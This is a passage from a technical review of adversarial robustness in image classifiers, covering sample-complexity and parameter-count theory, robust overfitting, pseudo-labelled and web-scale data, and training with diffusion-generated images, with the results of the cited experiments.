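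Before 2026, researchers had looked for guarantees that required fewer training examples by weakening the requirements slightly. One relaxation, called tolerance, tests the learner against changes of size $r$ but compares it with the best classifier for a slightly larger size, $(1+\gamma)r$. For example, with $r$ = 8/255 and $\gamma$ = 0.25, the learner is tested at 8/255 and compared with the best classifier at 10/255.

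In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) gave a simple learner for this setting. In the realisable case, it runs RERM once at the larger size, then labels each input by the majority answer of the resulting classifier in a small ball around that input. This removes the failures in the 2019 construction, because each mislabelled point there is isolated and most of the points around it are labelled correctly. However, they also found another class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance.

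The number of examples their learner needs is linear in $d$, with an extra factor that grows with the number of coordinates and with $\log(1+1/\gamma)$. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, and γ = 0.25, this factor is about 5,000, ignoring constants. Montasser's theorem removes the factor and doesn't require tolerance, so the main remaining advantage of tolerance is that one run of RERM is enough.

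Another relaxation requires a classifier to be right on most of the allowed changes to an input instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents this as a balance between average and worst-case performance. This relaxation can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In the 2019 construction, every classifier is wrong at only one point near each vulnerable input, so all would count as robust and the learner would need no examples.

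That saving comes from ignoring the failures that an optimisation-based attack searches for. A network could classify every image correctly under almost every allowed change and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

### Robustness and the number of parameters

Robustness may require more parameters as well as more examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest change in a function's output per unit of L2 change in its input. If $L=10$, an input change of length 0.05 can change the output by at most 0.5.

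Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. If each input has $D$ coordinates, then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nD}{p}}.$$

With about as many parameters as examples, $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt D$. Keeping $L$ constant takes about $nD$ parameters.

The proof starts with a fixed function and random labels. It assumes isoperimetry, which holds, for example, for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function of many coordinates takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. It is rarely close to +1 on half the examples and close to −1 on the others, so its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nD/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them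 fits is at most about $e^{\,p-nD/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nD/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison is highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experimental results than an estimate based only on the number of images.

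For ImageNet, they estimated that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones had between 100 million and 1 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the number of images and the effective dimension of the data. It uses 14 million images, but the usual training set has 1.3 million, which would reduce the estimate to about a tenth. It also assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They cite a measurement of about 40, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 560 million parameters even with 14 million images, and networks had already reached that size. However, they warn that such measurements may not capture the dimension that matters for the theorem.

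The law also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound of only $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary distributions, without the factor $D$, so about $n$ parameters may be enough. The number of parameters needed, like the number of examples, depends on whether the theorem covers a particular family of distributions or all of them.

The Lipschitz constant can also be misleading for a classifier, because multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, makes $L$ 100 times larger without moving any boundary between classes. von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced it with the average L2 distance from an input to the nearest boundary, and proved a matching law for this distance. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy labels with only about $n$ parameters must have boundaries close to typical inputs, and moving them away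 takes about $nD$ parameters.

They then trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training images. Wider networks had larger average distances, as the law predicts. But computing the exact distance is NP-hard, so they estimated it by attacking each image with growing budgets until the label changed. These estimates are upper bounds, and they would also rise if attacks worked less well on wider networks. The pattern also held for MNIST networks built from step functions, but these have no useful gradients, which makes distances measured by attack harder to trust.

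These laws concern how a model fits its training data, not its robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved one link. If labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, a model has mean squared training error $R$, and an attacker can move inputs by a distance ρ, then the model's robust test loss exceeds its robust training loss by at least

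$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.04$, $R=0.01$ and $L\rho=0.05$, the gap is at least 0.0175. A model that fits noise can therefore look more robust on its training data than on new data, even if it is very smooth.

For a model of fixed size, the lower bound on $L$ under isoperimetry grows as $\sqrt n$. Quadrupling the number of training examples doubles the minimum $L$, unless the model also grows or training stops before it fits the noise. Collecting more images may therefore bring less robustness than expected if the network stays the same size.

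## Experiments that vary the amount of real training data

The proofs show that robustness requires extra examples for some kinds of data but not for others, but they do not show which group photographs belong to. Researchers can test this more directly by training networks on different numbers of real images and measuring how clean and robust accuracy change.

### Training on subsets

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues varied the amount of real training data, after adversarial training had given very different results on two image collections. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% under attack. Its robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points higher on the training set than on the test set, a difference called the robust generalisation gap. The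 47% was the best published result in 2018, and later networks have far exceeded it.

To see how much the number of training images mattered, the researchers trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each larger subset contained all the images in the smaller ones, so the results did not depend on a new draw for each size. For each subset, they tried several network sizes and training perturbation budgets, and reported the best test accuracy at each attack budget. Ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, and training with the largest budget nearly always gave the best robust accuracy.

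On all three datasets, classifiers needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without an attack. This comparison is weak evidence, because a classifier's accuracy under attack can never exceed its accuracy without one, so it cannot reach a given level with fewer images.

The SVHN results are more informative because SVHN had enough images for the accuracy curves to flatten. Clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did.

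Schmidt and colleagues took the best result over many settings because they wanted to measure a property of the data rather than of one network. But they trained all the robust networks with PGD-based adversarial training on standard convolutional designs. The curves therefore show how many images that method needed in 2018, and a better method might need fewer.

### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 came from robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy when training goes on too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy peaked during adversarial training shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and then fell for the rest of training.

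The table shows robust accuracy on test images under L∞ attacks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Under L2 attacks, robust accuracy fell by 1 to 6 points on the three smaller datasets, but from 37.0% to 5.2% on ImageNet. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

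The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network as it was at its best point in training. Using the test images to choose that point could make the result look too good, so Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller network and chose the point using 1,000 images set aside from the training data. Robust accuracy was 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% they got when they used the test set to choose.

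Early stopping also accounted for much of the reported progress from newer training methods. TRADES, which adds a penalty for unstable predictions, had reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end. With early stopping, Madry and colleagues' older method reached 57.7% on the same network design and against the same attack.

Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, although they too lost much of it by the end of training, so robust overfitting does not mean that the networks were too large. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that sufficiently large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attack on new inputs. The proof requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation budget,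 and some robust generalisation gap remains. The proof also does not show that adversarial training would find such a network. Overfitting persists on larger image sets, and Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, observed it on ImageNet in experiments that added synthetic images.

Early stopping raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points without any new images, so the 47% figure overstated how much the shortage of images limited robustness. But the resulting 56.8% was still far below the 87% clean accuracy in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, so early stopping explains only part of the gap between robust and clean accuracy.

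### Training images that reduce robustness

Some training images make a network less robust. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest separately. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), accuracy under attack started to rise on the hard images and fall on test images. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. The rise and the fall were both stronger with larger perturbation budgets.

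Lee and colleagues concluded that the network was memorising the hard images' labels without learning anything useful for other images. The timing alone does not prove this, so they also removed hard images after 100 epochs and continued training on the rest. Robust test accuracy was higher than with the full training set. Removing hard images from ordinary training also raised clean accuracy, but by less.

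A linear classifier shows why an attacker makes hard images more influential. If an example lies at distance $m$ on the correct side of the boundary, its effect on the weights is proportional to

$$1-\sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

apart from the size of the input itself. An attacker with a budget of 1 moves a hard example from $m=1$ to $m=0$, which raises this factor from 0.27 to 0.50. For an easy example at $m=4$, the factor rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, attacks widen the difference between hard and easy examples in this way.

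Hard images may have wrong labels or look unlike the rest of their class, but finding the best cut-off for removing them is difficult. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images and soften their labels in proportion to their difficulty, to reduce memorisation. They report better robustness on several datasets and with several training methods. Part of the benefit may overlap with that of early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises many hard images.

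Another approach keeps all the training images but attacks only some of them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of the images in each batch, the small group used for one weight update. They tried three ways of choosing the quarter and trained on the unaltered versions of all the images as well. One method favours images with a small margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, ignoring the sign. Another favours images whose gradients point in a similar direction to the batch's average gradient. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

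| Images attacked in each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, favouring small margins | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, favouring typical gradients | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |

The choice of images clearly mattered in this experiment, but the comparison with full adversarial training is less convincing. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% with a similar network, the same budget and early stopping, so the 38% baseline was weak. Training time fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although Ye and colleagues describe the saving as nearly twofold.

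Favouring images near the boundary and removing hard images both reduce the influence of images that the network gets badly wrong. Under the first method, an image with a margin of −5 is a tenth as likely to be chosen for attack as one with a margin of 0.5.

### Adding images with pseudo-labels

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, including penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images. None clearly improved on early stopping, but adding 500,000 new images raised the best robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%. They used the test set to choose the best epoch, and robust accuracy varied by several points from one epoch to the next, so the 59.8% figure is probably somewhat too high.

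The new images came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They reasoned that a robust network has to give the same answer for every small change to an image, and that it can learn this even from an image whose correct label nobody has supplied. An ordinary network is accurate enough to provide approximate labels. Their method has three steps:

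1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images. Theirs had 96.0% clean test accuracy.
2. Use it to label the new images. These labels are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train another network on both sets of images with the TRADES loss, taking half of each batch from each set.

There were ten times as many new images as original ones, so training used each original image about 100 times and each new one about ten times.

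Carmon and colleagues took their extra training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of search-engine results shrunk to 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other images show something outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. They therefore trained a classifier on the ten classes plus an eleventh for everything else. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10's test images and kept the 50,000 images that the classifier scored highest for each of the ten classes. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

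The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published network | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, Carmon and colleagues' network with early stopping | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES with 500,000 added images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training with 500,000 added images | 96.4% | 0% |

The added images raised robust accuracy by 7 to 8 points and clean accuracy by about 5. They also stopped the overfitting that Carmon and colleagues had seen with the original images alone. The last row shows that more images are not enough without adversarial training.

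### Robust and ordinary gains on SVHN

SVHN allows a cleaner test because its 531,131 extra images already have correct labels, which Carmon and colleagues could hide and then restore. They used a budget of 4/255 and also trained ordinary networks on the same images:

| Training images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 73,257 labelled | 96.6% | 75.3% |
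| Extra images with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Extra images with correct labels | 98.2% | 86.4% |

Pseudo-labels were nearly as good as correct labels for robustness, but not for clean accuracy. They reduced the robust error by 43% and the ordinary network's error by only 15%.

With correct labels, the extra images reduced both errors by almost the same proportion. The ordinary network's error fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, a reduction of 47%, and the robust error fell from 24.7% to 13.6%, a reduction of 45%. The robust gain was seven times as large in percentage points, mainly because there were far more errors to remove. Schmidt and colleagues' clean accuracy curve may have looked flat because an accuracy close to 100% can rise only slightly, even when errors are halving.

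This weakens the case that extra data benefits robustness more than ordinary accuracy. The practical problem remains, because a robust network trained on 604,000 images made far more errors under attack than an ordinary network trained on 73,000 made on unaltered images. The extra images are also easier than the rest of SVHN, so a different set might give different proportions.

### Why pseudo-labels work in the Gaussian model

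Carmon and colleagues also proved that pseudo-labels can replace most of the labels in the Gaussian model, where each input is its class centre plus random noise. They set the noise variance to $\sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0 d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. When $d$ is large enough compared with $n_0$, a robust error of at most 0.1% takes at most this many examples:

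| Method | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$ | 0 |
| Pseudo-labels | $n_0$ | $288\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$ |

The learner averages the $n_0$ labelled examples to get a rough classifier, uses it to assign a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$ to each of $m$ new examples, and averages those:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i x_i=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\theta+\frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i g_i$$

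The bracketed term is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. If 70% are correct, it is 0.4. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the useful part of the average but leave it pointing along θ, and the noise shrinks as $m$ grows. To get the same signal-to-noise ratio as with correct labels, the learner needs about six times as many examples ($1/0.4^2$). The proof guarantees only that the term is at least 1/6, which corresponds to 58% correct pseudo-labels and 36 times as many examples. This factor of 36 accounts for much of the difference between 4 and 288 in the table.

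The theorem shows that a robust classifier in this model needs no more labels than an accurate one. It still needs far more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound requires, but almost all of them can be unlabelled. Zhai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently with a different procedure. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) extends the idea beyond Gaussian data by combining many slightly robust classifiers, which it trains on pseudo-labels from a classifier that is accurate but not robust.

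If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples belongs to either class and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled examples in total. For example, it needs four times as many when half are irrelevant.

### Irrelevant images and wrong labels

Carmon and colleagues tested whether the relevance of real images matters by replacing some of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from the same collection. They kept the number of images and the training procedure the same. Adversarial training gained almost nothing when all the images were random, gained noticeably when half were relevant, and came close to the full gain when about 80% were. The improvement therefore did not come simply from having more images or more variety.

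They also varied the number of added images and found that 100,000 gave about half the benefit of 500,000. With 40,000, the network did worse than the one trained without added images. They suspected this was because they had not adjusted the training settings for the smaller set. Their results cannot be used to reliably estimate how robustness would grow beyond 500,000 images.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently developed a very similar method. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, their best earlier method reached 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when the same images were labelled.

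They then gave half the images random wrong labels, and robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points. Errors made by a weak labelling network are more realistic because they tend to affect similar images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of these errors rose from 7% to 23%, but in ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for every percentage point of such errors. Label errors probably do less harm to robust accuracy because a mislabelled image can still teach a network to keep its prediction stable.

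The source of the images mattered more. When Uesato and colleagues took the 32,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, still far above 32.5%. However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) identifies settings where images from a different source improve robust accuracy more than images from the original source do.

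### How the attack and network size affect the gain

The measured benefit of extra data can depend heavily on the attack. Uesato and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with a 20-step gradient sign attack and with MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn:

| Network depth | Added images | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
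| 34 | None (TRADES) | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 34 | 100,000 | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 34 | 200,000 | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 34 | 500,000 | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 70 | 200,000 | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| 106 | 200,000 | 63.65% | 56.30% |

For a 34-layer network, adding 200,000 images appeared to raise robust accuracy by 5.07 points under the weaker attack, but by only 0.77 under the stronger one, MultiTargeted. Most of the apparent gain was therefore on images that MultiTargeted could still cause the network to misclassify. A weak attack can also hide a gain. Carmon and colleagues report robust accuracy of 64.9% for their network and 65.0% for TRADES under a C&W attack, although the two networks differed by 7 points under their tuned PGD attack.

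Deeper networks made better use of the new images. Uesato and colleagues found that networks trained on the larger sets were underfitting, since their robust accuracy was low even on the training images. Going from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy by almost 3 points under the MultiTargeted attack. But the comparison doesn't include a 106-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so it doesn't show how much the added depth would have helped without the extra data.

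They attribute the drop at 500,000 images to the larger share of irrelevant ones. Carmon and colleagues saw no such drop, but they selected their images differently and filled half of each batch with original CIFAR-10 images. The best number of added images therefore depends on how researchers select and use them.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used far more data than these experiments did. Their method, AdvXL, can train on over a billion web images because it reduces the computation needed for most of the training. The network first trains on shrunken images with only one or two PGD steps, then briefly on full-size images with three.

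Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses an existing text encoder, a network that turns a caption into a list of numbers. It trains the image network to produce a similar list for the matching image, even under attack. To classify an image, it compares the image's list with the lists for the class names.

The largest AdvXL network had about a billion parameters. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the previous best network. Training took about 12 times as much computation. The network had trained only against L∞ attacks, but its robust accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 2 was 70.4%, compared with the previous best of 56.2%.

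Wang and colleagues worked in stages, changing the network, the data and the length of training. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. "Images processed" counts every use of an image in the first stage of training, including repeats. The networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
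|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Large | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only the step from the second row to the third changed the data alone. It made the training set about ten times larger, so the network saw each image about a tenth as often, and robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Training for longer on the larger set added another 2.2 points. The first step changed only the network, and the last two changed two or three things at once, so the total rise of 15.7 points does not measure the effect of data.

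The extra images are probably worth more than the 1.4 points, because larger datasets also increase the benefit of longer training and larger networks. Wang and colleagues found diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet alone. With ImageNet alone, the huge network was only 0.2 points more robust than the large one, but adding ImageNet-21K widened the gap to 2.2 points. The comparison is inexact because the huge network also trained on smaller images and against a slightly stronger attack.

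Clean accuracy also improved at every stage. The largest AdvXL network made 24% fewer errors than the previous best network on unaltered images and 28% fewer under attack. As on SVHN, the two kinds of error fell by similar proportions, though here the larger network and longer training also contributed.

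## Experiments that add generated training images

Real images that resemble CIFAR-10's are hard to find. Carmon and colleagues took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images and labels. In 2021 two teams tried synthetic images, made by generative models trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. These raised robust accuracy by about three quarters as much as real images, and images from better generators later raised it by as much as real ones.

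### The procedure

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. Sample new images from the generative model and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Adversarially train a new network on batches that mix original and generated images.

With $n$ original images $x_i$ and $m$ generated images $\tilde x_j$ with labels $\tilde y_j$, the last step minimises

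$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J_\theta(x_i+\delta,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J_\theta(\tilde x_j+\delta,\tilde y_j).$$

The mixing ratio α is the share of original images in each batch. The teams mostly used the TRADES loss in place of $J$. Some generators can produce images of a requested class, such as frogs, so step 2 doesn't need a classifier to label them.

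An epoch still processes 50,000 images regardless of how many the generator has made, so the network sees each generated image less often when the synthetic set is larger. The largest run in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used 50 million generated images, with α set to 0.2, and lasted 2,000 epochs. The network saw each original image about 400 times and each generated image fewer than twice on average.

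### Results with the first diffusion models

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, generated a million images with DDPM, an early diffusion model. They compared these with 500,000 of the real images that Carmon and colleagues had selected, and with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack's main attacks and MultiTargeted:

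| Added to the 50,000 originals | 36 million parameters | 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| 1 million generated images | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 500,000 real images | 63.05% | 65.88% |

Gowal and colleagues later raised the larger network's robust accuracy to 66.10% by using 100 million generated images and training for longer. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no further adversarial examples on their networks, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness.

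Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, independently found a similar gain, from 53.1% to 60.6% with 10 million DDPM images. They also tested certified robustness using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. At an L2 budget of 110/255, certified accuracy was 58.6% without added images, 63.8% with 500,000 real ones and 66.2% with 10 million generated ones. A stronger attack cannot lower certified accuracy, so this is good evidence that the improvement is real.

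On ImageNet, which already has 1.3 million training images, the early gains were much smaller. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million generated images and raised one network's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% at 4/255. A smaller network gained only 0.18 points.

### FID and the choice of generator

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and compares the network's internal features. If the features of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

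$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a single feature, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 across the generated ones, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

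A generator that simply copied its training images would have an almost perfect FID and be useless here. Gowal and colleagues therefore added another test. They took 10,000 generated images, 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and found the nearest neighbour of each generated image in Inception's feature space. For an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each group. They compared five generators, each supplying a million images:

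| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (lower is better), but its images improved robust accuracy less. Sehwag and colleagues found larger mismatches between FID and robust accuracy when they trained networks on generated images alone. Images from a generator with an FID of 12.96 gave 43.5% robust accuracy, while images from another with an FID of 4.61 gave 32.4%.

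Sehwag and colleagues proposed a measure called ARC, based on how well a network can distinguish generated images from real ones under attack. Without an attacker the task is too easy to be informative, since a standard network recognised even DDPM's images with 98.3% accuracy. They therefore trained the distinguishing network adversarially at a range of budgets and measured the area between its robust accuracy and 50%, the level of guessing:

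$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(\text{robust accuracy at }\varepsilon-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

The area is small if small changes make the two kinds of image indistinguishable. DDPM scored 0.06, StyleGAN 0.32 and the other five generators between 1.09 and 1.55. This ranking exactly matched the ranking by robust accuracy, though the test covered only seven generators on one dataset.

They also proved a bound that explains why closeness should matter. Suppose each generated image is paired with a real one of the same class so that the average distance between partners, $w$, is as small as possible. For any classifier, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example then differs by at most $w$ between generated and real images. This follows from the triangle inequality. If a generated image is 0.2 away from its real partner, any adversarial example for one is at most 0.2 further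 from the other.

### More images and better images

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model whose CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for DDPM. A 267-million-parameter network trained with 50 million EDM images reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% clean accuracy. The best earlier network on RobustBench had 66.58% robust accuracy and 92.23% clean accuracy, and its training data included real images from outside CIFAR-10.

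The training ran for roughly two weeks on eight A100 GPUs, at about ten minutes per epoch. Generating 5 million images took about 11 hours on four of these GPUs.

To study the number of images, they trained a 36-million-parameter network for 400 epochs with different amounts of generated data. The table gives robust accuracy at the best point in training, chosen on held-out images, and at the end:

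| Generated images | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting shrank steadily as the number of generated images grew, and had disappeared by 500,000 images. In Rebuffi and colleagues' earlier comparison of DDPM, BigGAN and VDVAE, only DDPM's images prevented it.

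Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau after 500,000 images to the network being too small to use the rest. The length of training also limited the benefit. At their default mixing ratio of 0.3, training for 400 epochs uses about 14 million generated images, so it could not have used most of the 50 million. Increasing the set from 1 million to 5 million images added 0.70 points after 400 epochs but 1.44 points after 800 epochs with larger batches. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the length of training made the final result slightly worse.

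They varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps that EDM used, keeping the number of images at a million:

| Denoising steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% |

Within one family of generators, FID predicts robustness fairly well. Lowering FID from 2.48 to 1.82 added only about half a point of robust accuracy, so most of the gain comes from removing obvious defects. Even the poor images from five steps raised robust accuracy by more than 3 points compared with using no generated images. At 20 steps, robust accuracy was 63.35% when EDM generated images of a requested class, and 62.45% when it generated them without a requested class and a classifier labelled them afterwards.

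The ratio of original to generated images mattered mainly for weak generators. With the blurry Gaussian images, Gowal and colleagues got the best result when 80% of each batch was original. With a million EDM images, the best share of originals was 30%, and with 5 million, 20% was better than 30% by at most 0.2 points. Networks trained only on generated images reached 58.43% robust accuracy with DDPM images and 43.34% with BigGAN images, compared with 54.44% for training on the 50,000 originals alone. The BigGAN-trained network had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images, so those images were much easier to classify than real ones.

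### Why images without new observations help

The generated images depend only on the 50,000 original images, random numbers and the generator's design, so they contain no new observations of frogs or ships. Three explanations of why they help are consistent with this, and more than one may be right.

One explanation, suggested by Rebuffi and colleagues, is that generated images fill gaps between the training images and so cover more of the space that real images occupy. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's predictions only within the perturbation budget around each training image, and a test image usually lies outside all of those regions. The nearest-neighbour test supports this explanation for DDPM, whose images were closest to a training image 29.29% of the time and to a test image 29.17% of the time. If DDPM had copied the training set, its images would have been closest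 to a training image much more often. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, produced images whose nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time, and it improved robustness by less than a point.

Gowal and colleagues proved an idealised version of this explanation. A network with unlimited capacity and training can become as robust as one trained on the true distribution if three conditions hold:

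- The labelling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing images close to any realistic one.

They use this theorem to explain why Gaussian images improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points. But a million samples from a Gaussian would be very unlikely to include a realistic photograph, so the theorem does not explain a gain at that sample size. The gain is modest, a little over twice the standard deviation of 0.39 points across ten baseline runs, though robust accuracy improved at every tested share of original images between 50% and 90%.

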